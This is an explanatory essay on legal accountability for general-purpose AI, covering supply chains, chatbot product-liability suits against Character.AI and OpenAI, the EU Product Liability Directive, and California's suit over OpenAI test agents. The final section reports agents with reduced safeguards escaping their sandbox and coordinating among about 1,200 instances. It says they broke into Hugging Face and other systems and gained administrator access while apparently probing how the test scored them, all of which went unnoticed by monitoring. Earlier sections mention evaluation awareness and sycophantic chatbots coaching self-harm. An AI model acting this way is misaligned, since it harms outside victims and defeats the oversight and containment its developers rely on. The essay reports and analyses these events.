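# Who is accountable for general-purpose AI models as they approach general reasoning ability, and what regulators are likely to ask

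## Accountability, and why general-purpose models complicate it

A general-purpose AI model can do many kinds of task, such as drafting text, writing program code or analysing documents, because its developer trained it on a broad range of data. The second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) estimates that at least 700 million people use the leading AI systems every week. Many of them never deal with the developer, because they use the model through another company's product, such as a bank's website or an office program. When such a product causes harm, a court or regulator has to work out which of these companies must answer for it, to whom, and for what part of the outcome. This is a question of accountability, which has a narrower meaning in law and political science than in everyday speech.

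### What accountability requires

Mark Bovens's *Analysing and Assessing Accountability* (2007) defines accountability as a relationship in which an actor is obliged to explain and justify its conduct to a forum, such as a court, a parliament, an auditor or a professional tribunal. The forum can ask questions and pass judgement, and the actor may face consequences. All of these elements are required. A company that publishes a safety report is being transparent, but if no particular body can question the report or act on the answers, the company has not given an account in Bovens's sense. Consulting the public before a launch does not count either, because accountability concerns past conduct. The consequences can be informal, and the forum need not impose them itself. Bovens counts ombudsmen as forums, although in many countries they can only make recommendations, because parliaments and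 ministers may act on their findings.

Bovens wrote about public bodies in the European Union. Unlike a minister, who already reports to a parliament, a software company may not have to account to anyone until a statute, a contract or a lawsuit creates the duty. His definition still works well outside its original setting, and *Understanding accountability in algorithmic supply chains* (Cobbe, Veale and Singh, 2023) applies it to software. The paper contrasts it with a usage more common in the United States, which treats accountability as a virtue that a person or organisation displays and has led some engineers to try to build "accountable AI". Under Bovens's definition, the actor must be able to face consequences, which for now means it must be a person or an organisation.

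Moral responsibility differs from accountability because someone can be morally responsible for a harm without ever having to explain it to anyone. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computing and Moral Responsibility* (2012) lists three conditions for moral responsibility that most philosophers accept: the person had some causal control over the outcome, could have known what might follow, and was free to act otherwise.

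Liability is a legal duty to pay for harm or to suffer a penalty. It is one of the consequences that can end Bovens's sequence, so it is one form of accountability. Accountability does not always involve liability. A banking supervisor can make a bank explain its lending software and change it before any customer has lost money. Liability also does not guarantee an explanation, since a company that settles a claim may pay in full and explain nothing. An earlier version of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry warns that focusing on who must compensate whom tends to draw attention away from answerability, which is often what the injured person wanted.

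### The companies behind a loan assistant

Suppose a bank uses an AI assistant to read loan applications, ask for missing documents and recommend approval or refusal. A software vendor built the assistant but did not train its own model. The assistant sends each application to a general-purpose model that an AI developer trained and runs on a cloud company's servers. The accountability chain runs from the developer through the vendor to the bank and its staff, with the applicant at the far end.

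The names for these parties vary. The EU AI Act calls the bank a "deployer" because the bank uses the system under its own authority, and this is the more common usage. *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* (Reed, Austria and colleagues, 2026) calls the vendor in the middle the "deployer" and the bank the "user". Under either set of names, each party has different information about the system.

| Party | Knows | Controls | Often cannot see |
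|---|---|---|---|
| Model developer | Training data, test results, known failures | Training, updates, terms of access | What the vendor's customers use the model for |
| Vendor | Its own instructions and data connections | Choice of model, adaptation to lending, the tools within the assistant's reach | How the developer trained and tested the model |
| Bank | Its customers, lending policy and legal duties | Whether to use the assistant, how much authority to give it, human review | Faults that the developer or vendor found earlier |
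| Applicant | Their own finances, and the outcome | What goes into the application | Which companies and which software shaped the outcome |

A bank that trained its own model would fill the first three rows itself, and a regulator would have one firm to question. Brown (2023) points out in *Allocating accountability in AI supply chains* that once suppliers are involved, the bank needs information from them to meet its own legal duties, and a way to report faults back up the chain to whoever can repair them.

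That information is easily lost when companies use system prompts, which are standing instructions attached to a model, usually out of the end user's sight. Both the developer and the vendor can add one. According to *Position is Power* (2025), such additions can alter a model's behaviour significantly, and companies further along the chain are often unaware of them. If the developer's and vendor's instructions are harmless separately but produce biased recommendations together, it is unclear whether each company should be accountable only for its own instructions or also for their combined effect.

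The contracts do not help much. According to Cobbe and colleagues, large providers typically offer take-it-or-leave-it terms that let them change or withdraw the service and disclaim responsibility for the consequences of its use. In European data protection law, they usually claim to be mere "processors", who act on a customer's instructions, so that the main duties fall on the customer. The EU's Court of Justice has consistently held that who controls the processing in fact matters more than what the contract says. But this principle has an effect only if somebody brings a case or opens an investigation.

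### Many hands, and the accountability horizon

The difficulty is older than AI. Thompson (1980) observed that so many people contribute to a government decision that it is hard to hold any one of them morally responsible, which is known as the problem of many hands. He thought that the two common answers, blaming whoever is at the top of the hierarchy and blaming everyone collectively, both distort the idea of responsibility. He preferred to ask whether each official's act helped to cause the result and whether the official acted willingly, and then to examine the excuses one by one.

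The philosopher Helen Nissenbaum applied the problem to computing in the 1990s. *Accountability in an Algorithmic Society* (2022) recounts her observation that software is made in organisations where no one person makes all the development decisions, and that different groups of engineers write different parts, which often rely on software from elsewhere. The standard illustration is the Therac-25, a computer-controlled radiation machine that gave six patients massive overdoses over two years in the 1980s and contributed to the deaths of three. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy lists software errors, inadequate testing, a bad interface and poor follow-up of accident reports among the causes. The investigators found it hard to blame any single person, because each failing alone might not have been fatal.

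A workable answer for a single organisation is to treat the organisation itself as the actor. Bovens notes that most Western countries accept corporate liability, so a court can fine a company without first deciding which engineer was at fault. That doesn't work for the loan assistant, because several companies contributed to it. Cobbe and colleagues argue that each company also faces an "accountability horizon", a point in the chain beyond which it cannot see. A company generally knows whom it deals with directly, and perhaps whom those firms deal with in turn, but it may not know who is involved beyond that.

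The horizon is most damaging to risk assessment, on which many proposed and existing AI rules depend. To judge the risk of the loan assistant, somebody has to know both how the developer trained the model and how the bank lends. On this account, in many chains no party knows or controls both. Outsiders who try to map the chain face the same limit. In *Mapping the AI Supply Chain*, Cen, Gailmard and colleagues (2026) started from 36 model developers, ran automated searches through more than 13,000 public documents and found links among about 9,700 organisations. Public documents do not include private contracts, which would show who promised what to whom.

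How far a company's limited view of the risks should excuse it depends partly on whether the company chose that limit. Reed and colleagues think companies most likely keep knowledge of risks to themselves for commercial confidentiality, and a bank that never asked its vendor for test results is in a weaker position than one that asked and was refused. Other risks arise only when two companies' products interact, and both companies are really unaware of those. Reed and colleagues propose leaving primary responsibility with the regulated firm, here the bank, and adding duties for the others in proportion to what each contributed, knew, controlled and could have prevented. This seems the right direction, but it requires a regulator who can see the risks that each party cannot, and few regulators now have the powers or the staff for that.

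### What general reasoning ability changes

An older credit-scoring program did one thing, so its maker could define an error, measure how often errors occurred and tell the bank. The model behind the loan assistant has no single intended purpose, and the same model may be writing software for one customer and summarising medical notes for another. A developer cannot test for uses it does not know about. Percy and d'Avila Garcez (2026), in *The AI Accountability Ecosystem in the Era of Large Language Models*, add that a fault in the narrow models of the late 2010s mostly stayed within the industry that built them. A fault in a general-purpose model can affect every product that relies on it.

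The second change concerns AI agents, systems that work out how to reach a user's goal and pursue it over many steps, with tools such as a web browser or a payment service. If the bank tells its assistant to complete an application file, the assistant might query an outside database or pass part of the job to another AI system without anyone at the bank choosing that step. Reed and colleagues cite July 2026 press reports that an OpenAI agent had broken into another company's platform by itself.

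Employers answer for staff who use their own judgement, so a regulator might treat an agent as a member of staff. Reed and colleagues object that an agent's errors do not follow human patterns, and that legal responsibility for agents and machines usually depends on what the responsible person could have foreseen. The objection has some force, but even if a bank cannot predict which wrong payment an agent will make, it can predict that an agent with access to payments will sometimes make one. Percy and d'Avila Garcez suggest that sufficiently autonomous agents will themselves have to be held accountable, but it is hard to see what consequence such a system could face that would matter to it or to the person it harmed.

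Developers also discover some of a model's abilities only after releasing it. Bengio and colleagues attribute a growing share of recent improvement to techniques that developers apply after initial training, including letting a model use more computing power while it works on an answer. They also report that it has become more common for models to distinguish a test from real use, which researchers call evaluation awareness. A dangerous ability can therefore escape notice before release, and a developer who honestly reports that tests found nothing may be wrong.

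Finally, a language model will give plausible-sounding reasons for a recommendation if asked, but as Reed and colleagues stress, those reasons have no necessary connection with how the model reached its output. The actor's obligation to explain is central to Bovens's definition of accountability. A bank that forwards the model's stated reasons to a rejected applicant may be giving a false explanation, even if the applicant has a right to an explanation. The bank can still account for its own conduct by explaining why it chose the assistant, what it checked and who reviewed the refusal.

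The abilities behind these changes are growing quickly. In February 2026 Bengio and colleagues wrote that agents could reliably complete some coding tasks that take a human programmer about half an hour. METR, a research organisation that measures AI systems, uses a looser standard, the length of task that a model completes half the time. "Time Horizon 1.1" (January 2026) put GPT-5, which OpenAI had released the previous August, at 214 minutes, though a later correction lowered recent values by up to a fifth. By May 2026, "Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models" listed an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview at 16 hours or more, and METR warned that its tasks do not give reliable measurements above 16 hours.

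No agreed test shows whether any of this amounts to artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly the ability to match people across most intellectual work. The ARC Prize Foundation runs ARC-AGI-3, a set of puzzle environments that are all solvable by humans. When the test came out in March 2026, the best AI score was about 0.5%. In "OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3" (September 2026), the foundation reported that the model scored 62.7% with its standard supporting software and 99.9% with software that used features OpenAI had designed. The foundation said it was not claiming the model was AGI.

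### How legislators avoid defining AGI

Legislators have mostly avoided the question. The laws that single out the most capable models, often called frontier models, identify them using three kinds of proxy.

One proxy is training compute, the number of arithmetic operations used to train the model. The EU AI Act, as enacted in 2024, presumes that a model poses systemic risk above 10^25 operations. This threshold is practical because a developer can estimate the number before training ends, but it doesn't account for gains made after training. Another proxy is the developer's revenue. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act of 2025 combines a compute threshold of 10^26 operations with heavier duties for developers whose annual revenue exceeds $500 million. Revenue is easy to audit and using it spares small firms, but it describes the company, not the model. The third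 proxy is measured capability, which the EU Act also allows as a ground for classification. It is the closest to what legislators worry about, but it has all the weaknesses of the tests, including evaluation awareness and gaps like the one between 62.7% and 99.9%.

A court can therefore decide a case about an advanced model without deciding whether the model is AGI. Three more practical questions matter to the applicant the bank turned down and to the people in the lawsuits and investigations of 2025 and 2026: who has to answer for what the model did, what the companies tested before they released it or relied on it, and how the person affected can raise an objection with a body that has the power to change the result.

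## Lawsuits over chatbot harm and the rules of product liability

When families sued over chatbot-related deaths in 2024 and 2025, no statute had been written for such cases. Their lawyers used negligence and product liability law, which courts had developed around careless drivers and faulty machines, and state governments later added claims under consumer protection law. The type of claim determines what a plaintiff must prove.

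### What a claimant has to prove

A claimant in negligence must show that the defendant owed them a duty to take reasonable care and that the defendant's failure to do so caused damage the law will compensate. The evidence is about conduct, such as what a developer knew of a risk and what a careful developer would have done about it. In product liability, the evidence is mainly about the product. Under strict product liability, the claimant must prove that a defect caused damage, but not that anyone was careless. Economists defend this rule as an incentive for makers to prevent harm. A product can be defective because one item was made incorrectly, because the whole design is unreasonably dangerous, or because the maker failed to warn of a risk. Chatbot claimants usually allege a dangerous design or a missing warning.

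For a long time, it was unclear whether software counted as a product. The American Law Institute's influential 1998 restatement of product liability law defines a product as tangible personal property and includes other things only if people distribute and use them in a similar way. Software companies license their programs instead of selling them, and many used to write or adapt them for a single customer. Courts therefore tended to treat software as a service, and the supplier of a service is liable only if it was careless. Faulty software also usually caused financial losses rather than injuries, and courts leave purely financial losses mainly to contract law.

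Courts were even more cautious when the harm came from information. In Winter v. G.P. Putnam's Sons (1991), two people needed liver transplants after relying on a mushroom guide, and a US appeals court held that the ideas in a book are not a product. The EU's Court of Justice reached a similar result in 2021 in a case about the Austrian newspaper Krone, which had advised readers to leave grated horseradish on the skin for hours when it meant minutes. A chatbot is hard to place under these rules because its developer distributes it to millions of people, like a manufactured good, but it delivers words.

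### Garcia v. Character Technologies

Character.AI is an app in which users talk to invented characters. Sewell Setzer III, a 14-year-old in Florida, used it heavily, mostly to talk to a character modelled on one from *Game of Thrones*. He died by suicide in February 2024. His mother, Megan Garcia, sued the app's maker, Character Technologies, along with its two founders and Google, which she said had helped develop the technology. Her claims included product liability, wrongful death and intentional infliction of emotional distress, according to Akin Gump's *District Court Denies First Amendment Free Speech Rights for AI Chatbot* (2025).

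On 21 May 2025 Judge Anne Conway refused to dismiss most of the case. When deciding whether to dismiss a case, an American judge assumes that the alleged facts are true and asks only whether they would justify a remedy, so Garcia had not yet proved anything. Conway treated the app as a product for claims about defects in the app itself, such as the lack of an age check, but not for claims about the ideas or expressions in the conversations. The design claims could therefore proceed without contradicting the older cases about books.

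The defendants also argued that the First Amendment, the free-speech guarantee in the US Constitution, protected the characters' output. According to the Free Speech Center, Conway was "not prepared" to hold "at this stage" that the output was speech, but she allowed the company to rely on its users' right to receive it. These positions are hard to reconcile, because a right to receive speech presupposes that the output is speech. Character Technologies had pointed out that the First Amendment has barred similar claims against other media for decades. FIRE's *Garcia v. Character Technologies, Inc*, a case summary by a free-speech advocacy group, describes Conway's analysis as cursory. Futurism quotes her as answering that the defendants "fail to articulate" why words strung together by a language model are speech. She left the question open, and better-prepared defendants will raise it again.

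Conway dismissed the emotional distress claim but kept Google and the founders in the case. One theory against Google was that it had supplied a component of the app. That theory matters more than the speech ruling for an accountability chain like the loan assistant's, because it gives an injured user a claim against a company further up the chain, even though they never dealt with it.

No higher court reviewed Conway's reasoning. A defendant in federal court has no automatic right to appeal immediately when a judge refuses to dismiss a case, and Google and Character.AI agreed to settle in January 2026, according to Homeland Security News Wire's *How Should AI Be Regulated?* Other judges may find the reasoning persuasive but do not have to follow it. The law professor Eric Goldman had warned in *Addiction Lawsuit Against Character AI Can Proceed* that early wins like this one might give claimants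 false hope, and the settlement means Garcia's case cannot show whether he was right.

Character Technologies filed for bankruptcy in October 2026, citing serious legal, regulatory and operational difficulties. The Ukrainian news agency UNIAN reports in *Збанкрутілий ШІ-стартап виставив на торги особисті чати 21 млн користувачів* that 42 state attorneys general then tried to stop the company from selling the archived conversations of more than 21 million users, including over two million minors. Anyone who wins damages against a bankrupt company has to seek payment alongside its other creditors, so plaintiffs have a practical reason to sue a company like Google as well.

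### Florida and the governments that followed

OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT, faces many more claims. The Volokh Conspiracy's *The 12 Cases Consolidated as ChatGPT Product Liability Cases* (2026) describes a dozen private suits that a San Francisco court is handling together. The lawyers' request to join the cases covered eight of them, including five over the deaths of people aged 16 to 48. In four of the cases, the claimants argue that OpenAI broke California's criminal law against deliberately aiding or encouraging suicide. If a court accepts that a defendant broke a safety statute, the claimant can prove negligence more easily because the statute sets the standard of care.

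On 1 June 2026 Florida became the first state to sue OpenAI. It also named the company's chief executive, Sam Altman, as a defendant. The Washington Examiner's *Florida attorney general sues OpenAI and Sam Altman over deceptive practices* (2026) lists ten counts: four of deceptive and unfair trade practices, two of negligence, two of product liability, one of fraudulent misrepresentation and one of public nuisance, an old claim against conduct that harms the community at large, such as pollution.

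The trade practice counts avoid much of what makes the private suits difficult. The Florida Attorney General's Office's *Complaint* (2026) cites a test under which an act is deceptive if it is likely to mislead a reasonable consumer to their detriment. The state can therefore point to OpenAI's advertising without having to show why a particular person died. The statute also covers any "good or service", so these counts do not depend on whether ChatGPT is a product.

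In its negligence claim, Florida alleges that OpenAI failed to design ChatGPT safely, test it adequately or warn of its risks. Its main example is GPT-4o, a model from 2024. Florida says that OpenAI brought the launch forward to the day before a Google release and cut months of testing to one week, and that Altman personally overruled safety staff who wanted more time. Florida still has to prove these allegations, which rest largely on press reports and testimony from other litigation.

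Altman is a defendant because of the same allegation. A company officer can be liable for a wrong he took part in himself, but is not liable for everything the company does. Thompson approaches the problem of many hands similarly, by asking what each person's own act contributed. Altman has reserved the right to argue that Florida's courts have no jurisdiction over him, according to Tom's Hardware's *Florida seeks court ruling to officially classify Sam Altman and ChatGPT*.

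In July OpenAI moved the case to federal court, arguing that the count about children's data arose under federal privacy law. A federal judge returned it to state court, as Dickerson (2026) reported in September in *Judge sends Fla. OpenAI, Altman suit back to state court*. Besides money, Florida has asked for an order that would stop OpenAI from developing models without third-party guardrails and from offering ChatGPT to minors, according to Law360's *Fla. AG Seeks To Put Guardrails On OpenAI's Models*. The penalties could be substantial, because the statute allows up to $10,000 for each wilful violation. Tom's Hardware compares the case to New Mexico's suit against Meta, in which a jury found 75,000 violations and the maximum of $5,000 each produced a penalty of $375 million. In reply to Florida, OpenAI pointed to its protections for minors, including age prediction and tools for parents.

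Eight more states sued OpenAI on 14 October 2026, each in its own courts: Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia. They use the same lawyers, and *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) found large identical passages in their complaints. The states allege that OpenAI made ChatGPT agreeable to win users' trust, and that the chatbot then reinforced delusions, gave dangerous medical advice and coached people to harm themselves or others. Fortune's *States sue OpenAI, saying it gives life to 'cyberhacking agents'* (2026) reports that they also object to models that hacked into other companies, an issue that became the centre of California's own suit in November.

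In its fullest reply, reported in *Eight States Sue OpenAI, Alleging ChatGPT Harms Teens* (2026), OpenAI said that no system can be perfect, that many rival products lack its age-specific protections, and that policy should apply to the whole industry. The last argument is a reasonable objection to making policy by lawsuit, since an order against OpenAI binds nobody else, but it is not a defence in court. The states can point to Meta, which settled similar claims for $18 billion in August and then, Fortune notes, urged its competitors to adopt the same safety measures.

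Texas followed with a suit that also names Altman, according to Law360's *Texas Sues OpenAI, Altman Over ChatGPT Safety Claims*. Oregon sued on 17 November, seeking at least $2.035 billion. Its attorney general said no specific incident in Oregon had led him to file, according to KLCC's *Oregon AG sues OpenAI, claims company knowingly endangers teens* (2026). He did not need one to sue under consumer protection law. OpenAI repeated its answer to the eight states almost word for word. All these suits are at an early stage, and their main effect so far is to make OpenAI defend its safety claims in about a dozen courts.

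British Columbia's suit, by contrast, concerns a single event. In February 2026 an 18-year-old killed eight people in the town of Tumbler Ridge. OpenAI had banned the killer's ChatGPT account in June 2025 without telling the police. On 21 September the province sued OpenAI and Altman in federal court in San Francisco for negligence, aiding and abetting a mass shooting, and supplying a defective product. Narcity's *B.C. sues OpenAI, says one call could have prevented Tumbler Ridge* reports that the province is seeking, among other things, the cost of a new secondary school.

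OpenAI says it saw no evidence of an imminent attack when it closed the account, but that it would have reported the user under its later guidelines. Altman has apologised to the town. Gulf News' *British Columbia sues OpenAI over Canada school shooting* reports that OpenAI has asked the California court to dismiss separate suits by the victims' families because it thinks they belong in British Columbia, where damages would probably be lower. That argument would be awkward to use against the province, which chose to sue outside its own courts on the ground that OpenAI decided in California not to report the user.

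### The defences

Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act, a 1996 US statute, prevents courts from treating an online service as the publisher of information that someone else provided. It has protected social networks when their users post something harmful. It suits chatbots poorly because the model composes the reply, and the statute does not protect content that the company helped create. A developer might argue that the model only rearranges what other people wrote, but this argument seems weak because it would also apply to most authors. Mondaq's *What The Social Media Addiction Cases Foreshadow For AI Tort Litigation* also predicts that the statute will play a smaller part in AI cases.

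The article describes how claimants have got around Section 230 even against social networks. In June 2026 a California judge upheld a jury verdict that Meta and YouTube had harmed a child, finding substantial evidence that Instagram's design features caused harm regardless of the content. The judge rejected the free-speech defence for the same reason. Meta expects an appeals court to overturn the ruling.

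Conway had made the same distinction between design and content in Garcia, but it is harder to make for a chatbot than for a social network. An endless feed is the same feature whatever the posts are about, but a chatbot's tendency to agree with a distressed user appears only in the words it produces, so a complaint about that design is also a complaint about content. Claimants can more safely target design choices they can describe without quoting a conversation, such as a missing age check or a memory function that is on by default, though a jury is likely to find the conversations most disturbing.

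Relatives and survivors of a 2025 shooting at Florida State University sued OpenAI because the gunman had used ChatGPT. OpenAI has also argued that ChatGPT is not a product, and that AI chatbots are not liable when someone uses factual information to commit a crime (Field, 2026, *OpenAI Asserts ChatGPT Not Liable For 'Third Party' Crime*). The claimants amended their suits, and in November OpenAI asked the court to dismiss the amended versions too (Mathur-Ashton, 2026, *OpenAI Says Amended FSU Shooting Claims Still Fail*). If the court accepts that ChatGPT is not a product, the claimants could not rely on strict liability but could still sue in negligence.

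Another defence is that the user misused the product. Adam Raine, a 16-year-old, died by suicide in April 2025, and his parents brought one of the San Francisco cases. In its formal answer that November, OpenAI attributed the harm to his misuse of ChatGPT. It cited terms of use that require parental consent for minors and forbid using the service for self-harm, and said the chatbot had directed him to help more than 100 times. Misuse can reduce or defeat a product claim, but usually only if the maker could not reasonably have foreseen it. A company that markets its chatbot to families will find it hard to claim it did not foresee unhappy teenagers using it.

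Causation is probably the strongest defence. Courts have traditionally treated a suicide, or a crime by a third person, as an independent act that breaks the link between the defendant's conduct and the harm. They make exceptions where the act was a foreseeable result of that conduct, or where the defendant had a special duty to protect the person. OpenAI says in one of the Florida State University suits that it could not have known what the gunman planned and had no duty to warn anyone, according to Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*.

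The Tumbler Ridge claimants have a better answer to this defence, because OpenAI had already found the account alarming enough to ban. Their argument concerns what a careful company should have done with the information it had. The province must still persuade a jury that a call to the police in June would have prevented a shooting eight months later. The province says OpenAI has refused to show it the conversations, which are the best evidence of how much the company knew.

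### When the deployer answers for its chatbot

Moffatt v. Air Canada (2024), a much smaller Canadian case, shows that a claim can be simple when it concerns the deployer's own statement to a customer. After his grandmother died, Jake Moffatt asked the chatbot on Air Canada's website about reduced bereavement fares. It told him he could buy a ticket and apply for the discount within 90 days. According to another page on the site, the airline did not give the discount after travel, and Air Canada refused to pay.

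Air Canada argued before British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal, which hears small claims, that it was not liable for information from the chatbot. The tribunal understood this as a claim that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions, and called the argument remarkable. It held that a company is responsible for everything on its website, whether it comes from a fixed page or a chatbot, and that Moffatt had no reason to check one part of the site against another. He won about C$650 in damages for negligent misrepresentation, plus interest and fees.

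The tribunal did not need to know who had built the chatbot or why it was wrong, because Air Canada had given a customer false information and he had lost a definite sum by relying on it. Developers are harder to sue, because the claimant has to connect a design decision to a death or a crime through many conversations and another person's choices. The Air Canada decision does not bind other courts, but its reasoning would apply easily to the bank in the loan example if the bank's assistant misstated a loan's terms. The bank could then try to recover its loss from the vendor or the developer, subject to the contracts it had signed.

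### Europe's revised Product Liability Directive

European Union legislation has settled much of what American courts are still deciding. Directive 2024/2853 replaces the EU's 1985 product liability rules and covers products that companies place on the market or put into service after 9 December 2026. It counts software as a product, whether the software runs on a user's device or in the cloud, and treats the developer of an AI system as a manufacturer. A large update to an older system can count as a new product. The directive does not cover free and open-source software that nobody supplies in the course of a business.

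Some of the argument in Garcia could still reappear in Europe. The directive's preamble excludes information from the meaning of "product", giving the contents of e-books and media files as examples. A defendant might argue that a chatbot's advice is information too. The AI system probably remains a product under the directive even when its output is text, but the Court of Justice will have to decide.

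A product is defective if it does not provide the safety that a person is entitled to expect or that the law requires. The court must consider how people can be expected to use the product, the needs of the group it is meant for, and any ability it has to keep learning. The maker of a defective component is liable alongside the maker of the finished product if the component made the product defective and the product's maker integrated it or consented to its integration. A general-purpose model inside another company's app counts as an integrated component. Where several companies are liable, the victim can claim the full amount from any of them, and none can use a contract to exclude its liability to the victim. Injured people therefore no longer need to work out each company's share before they are paid, which removes much of the difficulty that the accountability horizon creates for them.

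The directive also makes the facts easier to prove. A claimant who shows that the claim is plausible can ask the court to order the company to disclose evidence, within limits that protect trade secrets. If the company does not comply, the court presumes that the product was defective. It presumes the same if the product broke a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent that kind of harm, or if it obviously malfunctioned in normal use. Once a defect is established, the court presumes that it caused the damage if the damage is typical of that defect. If technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult even after disclosure, the court presumes a defect or causal link that the claimant has shown to be likely. The company can rebut any of these presumptions.

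A developer, like any manufacturer, can still escape liability by proving that the state of scientific and technical knowledge did not allow anyone to discover the defect, although member states may exclude this defence in certain cases. A developer might try this defence if its model behaved well in tests because it detected that it was being tested. The defence would be weak if researchers had already described that type of failure in print, because the standard is whether anyone could have discovered the defect, not whether the developer did.

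Under the directive, only individuals can claim, and only for death, personal injury (including medically recognised psychological harm), damage to property not used exclusively for work, and the destruction or corruption of private data. It does not cover purely financial loss, invasion of privacy or discrimination. A family like Garcia's could therefore claim under it, but Moffatt could not, and neither could a company whose servers an AI agent had broken into.

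A directive works through national statutes, and the member states' deadline for passing them is also 9 December 2026. If a country misses that deadline, victims there cannot rely directly on the directive against a private company. National courts must interpret existing law in line with the directive as far as they can, but they cannot rewrite that law.

In 2022 the European Commission proposed a companion law, the AI Liability Directive, to cover some of the excluded losses. It would have applied to claims based on fault, including discrimination claims where national law allows them. Courts could have ordered disclosure about high-risk systems and, in some circumstances, presumed that a company's breach of duty had caused the AI system's output. In February 2025 the Commission announced that it would withdraw the proposal because it expected no agreement. Several governments had doubted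 the need for another law on top of the AI Act and the revised product rules, and the Commission was by then promising to cut regulation. A loan applicant who thinks a bank's assistant discriminated against them must rely on national law and on anti-discrimination and data protection rules, without the proposal's help with evidence.

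## California's lawsuit over the Hugging Face break-in

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the servers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets for other developers. The EU's new product rules would give Hugging Face no claim. American product liability law is also a poor fit, because OpenAI was testing the agents internally and had not sold them. California sued OpenAI on 16 November 2026 under unfair competition and public nuisance law, which are broader. Its allegations are unproven, and no court has ruled on them.

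### Who ran the test and who noticed the attack

OpenAI ran the test itself to measure how well its models could carry out cyberattacks. City & State Pennsylvania (2026) identifies the models as GPT-5.6 Sol and an unreleased model that was "even more capable". According to IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI After Rogue AI Agents Hacked Hugging Face*, OpenAI said in August that several models had taken part, mainly an internal research model with reduced safeguards.

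Developers have a good reason to reduce safeguards for a test like this, because testers learn little about what a model could do if it refuses to attack anything. But a tester who removes the refusals has to contain the model in some other way. OpenAI relied on monitoring and a sandbox, a computing environment meant to isolate the software under test from outside systems. The agents got out of the sandbox, and OpenAI did not realise what they had done until Hugging Face told it.

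Hugging Face's investigators recovered about 17,600 actions that the agents took between 9 and 13 July, and found that the activity inside the company's systems lasted about two and a half days. Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion on 16 July. OpenAI's "OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report" (August 2026) dates the company's discovery that its agents were the likely attackers to 20 July, four days after that disclosure. OpenAI, which ran the test, announced the finding the next day.

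METR's "Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration", published in August, found that about 1,200 agents, which OpenAI had meant to keep isolated, had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 of them joined the attack. METR thought the agents were mainly trying to work out how the test scored them, whereas Hugging Face's investigators believed they were looking for the test's answers. Neither explanation involves a person telling the agents to attack.

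This has led some commentators to describe the agents as if they were the responsible party. When the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel called their message boards the work of several AI "civilizations", critics complained that he was drawing attention away from OpenAI, as Fortune (2026) reported. The critics had a point, because OpenAI chose the models, reduced their safeguards, provided the sandbox and was supposed to monitor them. Nobody else in the accountability chain took part in those decisions, so this case is simpler than the loan assistant's.

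Hugging Face's chief executive, Clément Delangue, asked OpenAI to release the records of what the agents did and to give $100 million of computing power for building cyber defences. The Next Web's *Hugging Face is billing OpenAI $100mn for hacking it* notes that neither request was a lawsuit. Computer misuse laws usually require someone to have accessed the system knowingly or intentionally, which would have made a private claim for hacking difficult and is also a problem for criminal charges.

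### What California says OpenAI knew

State governments acted sooner than Hugging Face did. In early August, 15 attorneys general told OpenAI to preserve everything related to the intrusion, according to MLex's *US state AGs tell OpenAI to preserve materials* (2026). California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, served an investigative subpoena in September, according to the Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026). He needed the subpoena because California's frontier AI law did not require OpenAI to report the attack, as KQED's *How OpenAI's Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* explains.

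In the resulting case, People v. OpenAI Foundation, the defendants are the nonprofit OpenAI Foundation and the company it controls, OpenAI Group PBC, along with 100 placeholders for parties the state may name later. Unlike Florida, California has not sued Sam Altman.

The main dispute is whether the attack was foreseeable. OpenAI called it "unprecedented" when announcing it. CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack* reports that Delangue used the same word on television, which helps OpenAI because he speaks for the victim. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* calls the attack "entirely foreseeable". It alleges that OpenAI had been warning of AI-powered cyberattacks for nearly a decade and knew that its models could take destructive and deceptive actions to complete a task. It also alleges that,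 in the weeks before the attack, OpenAI ignored or missed signs that agents had already escaped and were misusing other organisations' resources.

An unprecedented event can still be legally foreseeable. *Law at the Speed of AI* (Blycha, Myint and colleagues, 2026) cites a line of cases holding that a defendant need only foresee the kind of harm, not exactly how it happens. An AI agent attacking an outside computer is the kind of harm one would expect from a cyberattack test that goes wrong. OpenAI can reply that it did foresee this, which is why it used a sandbox, and that it had no reason to think the sandbox would fail. That reply would be hard to sustain if staff knew that agents had already escaped and let the tests continue. If nobody noticed the alleged warning signs, the state could still argue that the monitoring was careless, but it would have a weaker case that OpenAI knowingly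 put the public at risk.

California also alleges that the Hugging Face attack was one of many incidents. OpenAI told the Attorney General's office that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing, but it had made only 27 of those incidents public by the time of the lawsuit. A loss of control could presumably be anything from a brief connection to the internet to a serious intrusion, so the larger figure is hard to interpret without a definition and does not mean that 80 attacks succeeded. The gap between the two figures matters more for accountability, because it suggests that outsiders had been judging OpenAI's safety record on about a third of the incidents.

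Other alleged incidents involved the code repository RubyGems, the Wikimedia Foundation and OpenAI's own infrastructure, where agents are said to have obtained administrator-level access to critical systems. IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* reports that agents also allegedly took non-public data from Australian government websites in June, a month before the Hugging Face attack. In September, Fortune (2026) reported that the Nightingale collective, a group of independent researchers, had traced agents, apparently OpenAI's, to several more websites.

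The most specific allegation about oversight concerns 20 September, after OpenAI had strengthened its security. An agent allegedly left its sandbox during a training run and contacted an outside chatbot. OpenAI's systems detected this within minutes, but according to the state, nothing stopped the run automatically, and it continued for two more hours until human reviewers intervened. If that is accurate, OpenAI had fixed the detection problem from July but could not yet act promptly on what it detected.

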